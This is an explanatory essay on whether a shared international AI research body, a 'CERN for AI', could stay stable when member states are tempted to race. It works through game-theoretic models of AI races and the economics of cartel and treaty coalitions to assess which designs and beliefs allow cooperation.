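# Can an international AI research body hold together when its members want to race?

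## Shared AI research bodies and what makes one stable

A shared AI research body is an institution in which several states jointly fund, govern and carry out AI research. Most proposals for one use the name "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory founded in 1954. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, CERN pooled money and expertise for research on a scale beyond the means of any single country. Advocates hope the same arrangement could make advanced AI safer or spread its benefits more widely.

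CERN is an imperfect model for AI because it has mostly done fundamental science, while advanced AI promises more tangible gains to whoever develops it first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists new markets, influence over technical standards and military advantage. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.) Most leading developers are companies in the United States and China, which are already rivals. Both the companies and their governments therefore have a race incentive, meaning that they expect to gain from developing AI faster than their rivals. A state with a strong race incentive may refuse to join a shared body, join and cheat, or leave once it has learned enough. How much this matters depends on what the body requires of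 that state.

### What members give up

The label "CERN for AI" has been applied to several different kinds of project. The Simon Institute, a governance think tank in Geneva, found 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that had used it, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay that opposes the idea. Some people meant a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, and others meant an institute for testing models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, or a joint project to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The proposals are easier to compare by what each would require its members to give up.

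- An exchange network asks members only to share findings. An example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose launch *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) dates to November 2024.
- A joint safety laboratory asks for money, researchers and access to models, and studies how to make AI safe without trying to build the strongest system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sketches one under the name AI Safety Project.
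- A joint frontier laboratory builds advanced models itself, while members keep their own national programmes. Seven European countries launched such a project, the European Future AI Lab, at the start of December 2026.
- A sole-developer design asks members to ban all frontier AI development outside the shared body. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the example here, a proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

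Only the sole-developer design obliges anyone to stop racing. The European Future AI Lab imposes no such obligation. It is a non-profit project that combines public computing time with 800 million euros of private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over one billion euros and says the lab aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. To the United States and China, a laboratory with that aim is another competitor. The same is largely true of the institute that Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed, which the United States would fund and govern together with "like-minded" allies. Such bodies may well hold together, since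 their members are not each other's main rivals, but they leave the rivalry with outsiders unchanged.

A joint safety laboratory could more plausibly include rivals. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) survey proposals from a worldwide moratorium to an international monopoly, and think that joint safety research might succeed even if the others fail. They reason that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The weakness of such a laboratory is that it would not build the leading models itself, so it would have to ask companies for access to them. Chatham House notes that companies will want to keep their data, model designs and engineering insights to themselves.

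Some proposals fit more than one of these categories. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, would start with a small coalition of companies and countries working on secure chips and data centres. Over time, the coalition would become the leading developer of advanced AI. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* includes how far the project would replace existing laboratories among the unsettled details of a "CERN for AI", so his version could become a joint frontier laboratory or something close to a sole developer. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) instead describes one facility that does the frontier training and a separate agency that monitors everyone else. Under this plan, only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power.

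### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of rivals deciding whether to hold back. The better known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other or stay silent. It began as a thought experiment at the research institute RAND in the 1950s, and RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies it to the AI race. In the table below, two states, A and B, each choose between holding back on AI and racing. The payoffs are illustrative, with A's listed first in each cell, and higher is better.

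| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This outcome is the table's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

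The stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are now two Nash equilibria, one where both states race and one where both hold back, because in either case neither state gains by changing course alone. With these payoffs, A does better to hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above 50%. If being the only one to hold back is a disaster, worth −3 instead of 1, that chance must be above 83%. Two states can therefore prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race because each doubts the other.

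Researchers disagree on the important question of which game describes AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the change from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence both limit the dangers of advanced AI, and concludes that the race is a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the older model. For Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on the advantage of being first and the perceived risk of going fast. States are more likely to accelerate when the advantage is larger. They may still accelerate when the risk is larger, but cooperation becomes more stable.

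Members that want to race may have nothing to gain from a deal. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models two developers who choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Each gets 2 points if both are unsafe but only 1 if both are safe, which game theorists call a deadlock. A deal can become worthwhile only because danger builds up over the whole race. Two developers who are always safe end with 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe end with 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore the better result once the chance of disaster passes about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. These are stylised games, and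 the 13% is not a forecast. But they suggest that governments which disagree about how dangerous AI is may also disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate.

Repeated play can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states in the first table play every year, and one act of cheating ends their cooperation for good. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 this year, then 2 instead of 3 in every later year. Keeping the rules is therefore at least as good as cheating if a state values each year at least half as much as the year before. But if the first state to build a sufficiently powerful system could dictate terms to everyone else, the others would have no later round in which to punish it. Abraham and colleagues therefore begin with a game that the two countries play only once and exactly one wins.

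Promises also face the commitment problem, which is the inability to bind oneself today to a bargain one will later want to break. A state that is behind in AI may sincerely offer to share whatever it discovers, but once it is ahead, it has good reason to reconsider. Companies handle this problem by signing contracts that courts enforce. No court can compel states in this way, so a shared research body has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that members keep out of their own interest.

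### Three tests of stability

A shared AI research body is stable if it meets three conditions. The participation condition requires that each member does at least as well inside the body as it would by refusing to join or by leaving (its outside option). The compliance condition requires that each member does at least as well by keeping the rules as by secretly breaking them. Durability requires that the first two conditions still hold ten years after the founding, despite changes in power and in government.

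A body can meet the participation condition but fail the compliance condition, as in the prisoner's dilemma table. Two states expect that without an agreement both will race and get 2 each. Mutual restraint gives them 3 each, so both sign. Once inside, each can get 4 by racing in secret while the other holds back. Both sign only if each believes that its refusal would set off the race. In a larger group, a state might expect the others to hold back without it. Its outside option is then closer to 4 than to 2, so it stays out.

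Even if inspectors could see inside every large data centre in the world, so that no member of a sole-developer body could hope to cheat, a state far ahead of the rest might still decline to join. MAGIC would distribute the benefits of its research equitably among signatories, which Hausenloy and colleagues present as an incentive for states that "would otherwise be sidelined in a technology race". It is an incentive for those states, but the leader would have to give up a good chance of winning outright in return for an equal share. The proposal expressly leaves political feasibility aside and does not explain why the leader would accept.

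A shared research body can fail even if no member cheats and no technical surprise occurs. Rendall and colleagues recount that in early 2025 a new American administration's Department of Government Efficiency targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. These employees made up most of the federal staff working on AI, including those working on AI safety. A network of national safety institutes is only as stable as the governments that fund them, and a clause about sharing findings would not have changed the administration's decision.

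A body can pass all three tests without being useful. An exchange network requires so little of its members that they have hardly any reason to stay out or cheat, but it restrains none of them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the politically realistic version, a new laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety, and that a version that would help, such as a general pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies, is probably unachievable. It recommends binding red lines first, then an inspection agency. This assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research, and someone who thinks the technical problems are harder could reasonably disagree.

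### How a research body differs from a ban

States could also agree to halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The three tests apply to such a ban as well. But if the ban collapses, a state that has obeyed it has roughly what it had at the start, whereas a member that leaves a research body takes home some of the knowledge the body has produced.

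The stag hunt table shows how joint research can make the body unstable. At the founding, staying in is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 4, so members obey. Suppose each year of joint research adds half a point to the value of racing alone and nothing to the value of staying. The two are equal after two years. After three, racing alone is worth 5.5, and the body's own success has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If research raises the value of staying just as fast, staying remains the better choice. A research body's stability therefore depends on which value grows faster, which is hardly an issue for a ban.

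The people who design such bodies recognize the danger. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways to get today's capabilities from smaller, better understood systems. They warn that the same methods could make the largest existing models much stronger. They therefore want findings vetted before anyone shares them, even with researchers from member countries. Brundage suggests dividing up the algorithmic secrets so that a single leaker or defector could give only limited help to a rogue project. He concedes that this may go too far, because a laboratory whose staff see only fragments of its work will find it harder to earn outsiders' trust. It would then have to rely on its lead in computing power.

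Secrecy also creates a membership problem. States join partly for benefits that the body can deny to outsiders, such as access to its models or time on its computers. Anything the body publishes gives them no reason to join, because they can use it without paying a subscription. This is true of the benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets that Chatham House lists among the possible products of a joint safety laboratory. Benefits reserved for members do attract states, but they are also what a departing member would take with it.

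Safety research is a partial exception. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues see the same logic in spreading methods for keeping AI under control. A state that left a joint safety laboratory with only such knowledge would be a safer rival. But safety research and capability research overlap, as the warning about MAGIC's smaller systems shows, and a laboratory may not know which kind it has done until someone applies the result.

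The sole-developer design is the most vulnerable to a member leaving to race, because it combines a shared laboratory with a ban on development elsewhere. The shared laboratory keeps advancing while the members' other laboratories are stopped, so a member that left with the shared findings would have a lead over its rivals. It would still need chips to use those findings, which is why MAGIC's members would restrict the supply of AI chips as well as the training of models.

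## Why states are tempted to develop AI alone

A state that refuses to join a shared research body, or leaves one, must still compete with everyone else developing AI. The value of going alone depends on the state's chance of winning that race, how much it would suffer if a rival won, and the chance that somebody's haste causes a disaster for all of them. Researchers have built several game-theoretic models of this situation. The models use invented numbers, so they cannot forecast what the United States or China will do, but they can show which beliefs would lead a government to race. Most of them treat a state as a single player, although companies do much of the development.

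### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and many later models adapt it. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The less capable team wins because it chose less safety, and its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

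A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader would like to be careful, but the follower could then overtake it by being less careful. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until the follower has nothing to gain by overtaking. This happens when safety equals the capability gap divided by e (or 1, if that is smaller), where e measures how much each team minds the other winning. With a gap of 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.6. The follower can expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which would lower its expected payoff below 0.3 too. With the same gap and e = 1,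 the leader's safety falls to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

In the example with e = 0.5, racing is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to the follower. If a shared body were certain to build a safe AI and gave each of them an even chance of controlling it, membership would be worth 0.75 to each, so both would join. But if the gap were 0.45 instead of 0.3, the leader could race at a safety level of 0.9, and racing would be worth 0.9 to it. It would stay out, while the follower, which could expect only 0.45 from racing, would still want to join.

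The overall danger depends on the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

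Lower enmity always reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than carelessness. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge and list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. This is about as direct an argument for a shared research body as the racing models offer. But it concerns the safety of the world, and a leader who is comfortably ahead may still do better alone.

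### When the follower gambles

In that first model, each team makes one decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about the technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The most capable version offers the best chance of winning but the highest risk of disaster. A state that waits learns more, but its rival may deploy in the meantime. Losing is bad, but never as bad as a disaster.

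According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the danger is greatest when the two rivals are neck and neck, provided that enmity is moderate or the follower is not very capable. Such a follower does not use the risky technology until it has caught up. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly close behind, the follower cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues derive these results for the safest equilibrium available, so real states that fail to coordinate could do worse.

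If a shared body spread knowledge among its members, a desperate and capable state that is behind could be more careful, but a weak state that had given up might start to compete.

Safety research can also backfire, because people take more risks with a technology once it seems safer. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. If the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states use it at every stage. Slightly above 17%, the state that is behind holds back, and the overall danger drops. A safety advance that lowered the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make the race more dangerous. Further improvements do help, and at high enmity they start to help sooner, because the states are already reckless. A joint safety laboratory would have to consider this effect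 before it published a partial solution. The effect also weakens the case for assuming that a departing member can take safety knowledge home without doing harm.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity between competitors is at its maximum, the danger is greatest if they all know one another's capabilities. This is awkward for a shared research body, whose members would learn much about one another. But the finding depends on the assumption that the competitor with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

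*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a lead as improving a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. The size of the improvement depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m = 1, 73% if m = 5 and 88% if m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because carelessness improves a state's chance of winning by more.

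In this model, openness leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap in capabilities, but to cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. The harm outweighs the benefit only when the race is highly decisive. In the main example, with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below about m = 6 and more dangerous above it. Both are at least as dangerous as when states do not know even their own capabilities, but no government can choose that condition.

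Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. In response, the United States rapidly built intercontinental missiles. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup. The Soviet satellite Sputnik, also launched in 1957, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the space race. These cases show the mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, not as a test of the model.

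Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it spent heavily to get one. If AI follows the same course, inspections inside a shared body would help most early on, while nobody is sure what works, but near the finish two close rivals could learn from them exactly how close they are.

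The model also allows the loser of the race, not only the winner, to cause a disaster. The more the eventual loser's carelessness contributes to the danger, the less each state invests in safety, because the others share the benefit of its caution. States that belong to a joint laboratory but keep separate programmes would still have this problem.

### Race, pause or mistrust

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops this limit, which changes the possible outcomes. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built (a safety level of 0.85). This is a rough estimate based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave disasters this severe at least a 10% chance. A state that pauses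 avoids the risk of losing control but is slower.

Four other quantities determine the result:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. With W = 1, a C of 3 means that losing control is three times as far below defeat as victory is above it.
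- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how far luck can outweigh capability and speed.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Each figure is what a state can expect from the combination of choices at the top of its column.

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
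| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is below about 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both race. When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. When C is above about 8.9, pausing is better even against a rival that races.

The fourth outcome, in which only the follower races, requires a gap between the leader and the follower. If the gap is 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and still 62% when it pauses and the follower races. Because the leader is more likely than not to win even if it pauses, it pauses on its own once C passes about 1.35. The follower races until C reaches about 3.6, so only the follower races between those values. Above 3.6 both pause, and they don't need to trust each other because the leader would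 pause anyway.

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two boundaries for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty has a similar effect, since sprinting is less attractive to a state that may not win. Doubling σ to 0.2 puts the boundaries at 0.8 and 2.2.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that governments increasingly behave as if C were high. Its evidence includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence is weak because signing a declaration requires little sacrifice, and none of these governments stopped developing AI.

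States also give up unusually little by pausing in this model. If both pause, one of them still ends up with a superintelligence, and a perfectly safe one. A long ban would require a government to give up superintelligence, at least for a time, so the model probably makes a ban look more attractive than it is, and it is a better description of a careful joint project.

### Is winning alone worth it?

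The same formulas can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, so much of the dispute over which game describes AI is about the size of the numbers. A model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND reduces this dispute to one comparison. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c when AGI arrives. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game, such as a stag hunt, if it is less than c.

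If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the temptation is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the two governments put the shared cost at 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they put it at 20, they are in a coordination game, and each will hold back if it is sure that the other will.

In a second version, each country fixes its policy until AGI arrives and earns something from AI in every round before that. With a cost of 10, the net temptation is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 6 more per round. An agreement of this kind therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer. If faster development also brings in more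 money before AGI arrives, which is easy to imagine when companies sell each new model, the temptation grows.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about survival. If so, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The rival would stay passive only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win the race itself. A system able to overpower a nuclear state would also endanger its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded it could dominate politics at home. Rendall and colleagues add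 that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

If these dangers make winning alone worth less than mutual restraint, the race is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The argument is convincing to a government that accepts all its assumptions, but one that wants supremacy for its own sake, expects its rival to back down, or is confident that its engineers can keep control may still rank winning alone first. Even two governments that accept the whole argument could race out of mistrust.

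*Against racing to AGI* disputes another part of the case, the belief that the winner could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, countries would have much less reason to fear losing, because they could resist together and might catch up. According to Katzke and Futerman, a decisive advantage would require a sudden gain in military power, since rivals could match a gradual one, and the new system would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. If AI instead spreads through economies over years, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough parity.

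This objection implies a lower W in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. A state then risks less by holding back, because it would recover if its rival betrayed it and could retaliate in later rounds. But it also has less reason to accept an expensive shared body, since losing the race would no longer be a catastrophe.

### Which beliefs leave room for a shared body

In that model, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equally capable states that both put C above about 8.9 would each pause even if the other did not, so they would not need a shared body to restrain them. They might still want a joint laboratory to share the costs.

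Between 1.6 and 8.9, a shared body can help. Each government wants to hold back but needs to know that the other is doing so, and working together under inspection could provide that assurance. Making the inspection good enough to do this is a separate difficulty.

Below 1.6, better inspection alone would not prevent a race, because each state would race even if it were certain that its rival had paused. A body that relied on mutual trust would therefore fail. The members would have to change the payoffs, either by punishing a state that races or by sharing the winnings. Two governments that put C at 1 are in a prisoner's dilemma when the winner takes everything. If a shared body could credibly guarantee the loser 30% of the value of a safe win, W would fall to 0.7 and the same two governments would be in a stag hunt. But the winner would have to honour the guarantee after winning, when it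 has the least reason to do so.

Governments also need to agree roughly about the danger. Suppose one state puts C at 1 and its equally capable rival puts it at 3. The first will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer a mutual pause, but it races too because it expects the first to race. Convincing the second state that the danger is even greater would not produce mutual restraint, because if its estimate rose above 8.9, it would pause while the first went ahead. One sceptical government is therefore enough to prevent a mutual pause.

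When one state is clearly ahead, the follower may be the one that needs persuading. *The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the follower gives up one line of technology and the leader shares knowledge from other areas in return. In that model, the pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. The leader could share this knowledge through a joint research body, provided that the knowledge does not help the follower build the technology it has given up.

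## Which states join, and how many stay

A state in a large group may stay out of an agreement because it expects the others to hold back anyway. Economists call this free riding. They have worked out how many members an agreement can keep despite it, first for price-fixing cartels and later for environmental treaties, and have usually found that it can keep very few.

### Internal and external stability

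d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, supplied the basic definitions. In their model, some of the firms in an industry form a cartel and cut their output, which raises the price. Outsiders sell at the same high price without cutting output, so they always earn more than members. They quote the economist George Stigler, who remarked that the promoter of a merger gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

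A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. A firm thinking of leaving a cartel of five has to consider what outsiders earn when the cartel has only four members, because its departure would lower the price. The drop in price can be enough to keep the firm in the cartel.

With a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable cartel always exists. The proof starts with a cartel of one and adds firms for as long as the next one gains by joining. The cartel is stable when this process stops, which happens at the latest when every firm has joined. But it can stop very early. In the paper's worked example, the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred.

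### Ten states and one common good

Several economists then applied these definitions to treaties. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett concluded that treaties can achieve little more than separate action when many countries share a resource. The following example uses a simpler model from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), with invented numbers.

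Ten identical states can each contribute to a common good, for instance by holding back on dangerous AI work. Each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by 2.5 and raises every state's payoff by 1, including the contributor's. A state that contributed alone would therefore lose 1.5, so no state contributes without an agreement. If all ten contribute, each gains 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. Coalition members decide together whether to contribute and stick to that decision, while outsiders contribute nothing.

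| Members | Each member gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (contributing is not worthwhile) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 |

A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would get nothing. An outsider gets 3 and would get only 1.5 as a fourth member, so it stays out. A member of a coalition of four would likewise gain by leaving, because the other three would carry on without it. The same is true of every larger coalition. The coalition of three produces a total gain of 22.5, of which the seven outsiders receive 21. If all ten states contributed, the total would be 75.

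Now suppose that members also receive an exclusive benefit, g, such as access to the body's models. Without this benefit, leaving a coalition of four or more is worth 1.5 more than staying, so if g is at least 1.5, no member gains by leaving, even when all ten states have joined.

A state that leaves may also expect a race prize, r, which depends on the beliefs about winning described in the last section. In that case, the members-only benefit, g, must be at least 1.5 + r. For a prize of 4, members would need a benefit of 5.5, more than twice what they contribute. With no members-only benefit, any prize above 0.5 breaks up even the coalition of three.

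The example treats g and r as fixed, but both could change as the coalition grows. A state that leaves to race has better prospects when more of its rivals are holding back. Members must also divide benefits such as computing time, while benefits such as access to a model lose little value when more states share them. A body that offers mainly computing time could therefore become less stable as it expands.

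### Why large coalitions tend to achieve little

If each contribution in the example cost 9.5 instead of 2.5, all ten states would stay. Nine members would not gain by continuing without the tenth, so any departure would end the agreement. But each state would gain only 0.5 from full cooperation, for a combined gain of 5. In Barrett's model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of a contribution divided by its benefit to each state. A higher cost therefore makes the stable coalition larger and the gain from full cooperation smaller.

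Contributions in this model are all or nothing. If members can choose how much to do, and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, the stable number is again about three. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a short derivation. Each member of a coalition of m does more than it would alone, by an amount proportional to m − 1. In suitable units, a member that leaves gains (m − 1)²/2 from doing less itself and loses m − 1 because the others then do less. With three members, the gain and the loss are both 2, but with four, the gain is 4.5 and the loss is only 3. The severity of the environmental damage cancels out, so a more dangerous problem does not produce a larger coalition.

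*The economics of international agreements for the protection of environmental and agricultural resources* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives a numerical example with ten countries. A stable coalition of three raises total benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise them to 200,000. With other cost and benefit curves, the stable coalition can include anywhere from none of the countries to all of them. In the model in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), a stable coalition never has more than two members if members can leave freely.

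Real treaties are much larger, and the average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Either these treaties require little, or the models leave out something that holds them together. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which imposes strict obligations to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But for a rich country, at least, those measures were worth carrying out even alone. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of the 1995 report, cites an American government estimate that joining would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion. Carrying out the same measures alone would still have brought it $1,373 billion.

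An exchange network for AI could likewise attract many members by requiring little of them, and still prepare them for a stricter agreement. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and working up to a full ban on dangerous development. But even if many states signed up at the start, that would be weak evidence of which ones would stay once the ban took effect.

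Repeated play does not necessarily allow more states to cooperate. In theory, the threat to end all cooperation after one act of cheating can deter cheating among any number of patient states. But with ten states, the other nine would have to give up their own gains to punish one cheat, and they would be tempted to renegotiate. Barrett adds the condition that the punishers must not prefer to renegotiate. With the numbers in the ten-state example, at most three states can then cooperate fully, the same number as before.

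Barrett infers that free riding limits cooperation more than cheating does, because a threat strong enough to stop a state from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Harstad points out that compliance can be harder to secure than participation, since a cheat benefits from the others' restraint until they notice. This objection is important for AI, where a breakout might stay secret for months.

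### When the common good is research

The treaties discussed so far ask members for restraint. In *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006), Barrett asked whether a treaty would do better if it paid for research into a new technology and its adoption. His answer was generally no, according to Hoel and de Zeeuw's *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (2010). Countries may well fund the research, because the project fails if any of them pays less than its share. But each country then prefers to leave the cost of adopting the technology to the others. The exception is a technology that becomes more attractive as more countries use it.

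Governments don't need a treaty to persuade them to adopt powerful AI, so Barrett's problem applies better to a safety method that protects everyone but makes AI slower or more expensive. A joint safety laboratory could develop such a method and then find that no member wants to use it first.

Hoel and de Zeeuw reach a more hopeful result by letting research reduce the cost of adoption. In their example, each of 20 countries gains 1 for every country that adopts a clean technology, and adoption costs each country 225 divided by total research spending. Without a treaty, the countries might together spend 225 on research, which lowers the adoption cost to 1, just low enough for each to adopt for its own sake. Each country's net gain would then be 7.75.

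A coalition of 16 can do better by spending only 60. Research and adoption each cost a member 3.75, so each member gains 16 − 7.5 = 8.5, while the four outsiders gain 16 each without paying anything. If one member left, the other 15 could gain only about 7.25 each by continuing, so they would do better to dissolve the coalition and return to the outcome without a treaty. No member leaves, because the leaver would then gain 7.75 instead of 8.5. Without that outcome to return to, the stable coalition would have ten members, each gaining about 0.5.

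This result requires members to stay after the research is finished. Hoel and de Zeeuw assume they do, but note that each country would prefer to be outside if it could choose again at that point. In the climate case, a country that left would avoid the cost of adoption. A state that left an AI laboratory would take the findings and use them, which is more tempting and does more harm to the remaining members.

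Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, model countries that limit emissions and invest in green technology. They find that a treaty fixing both never has more than three members, but one fixing only emissions can have many more.

The reason is what economists call the hold-up problem. A country with plenty of green technology can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for larger cuts at the next negotiation. Countries therefore invest too little in the technology when a negotiation is near. A full coalition avoids this by signing a long agreement. If one expected member stays out, the others may prefer a short agreement, so that they can bring that country in next time, and they invest little in the meantime. This makes staying out less attractive, because the absent country would also have benefited from their investment.

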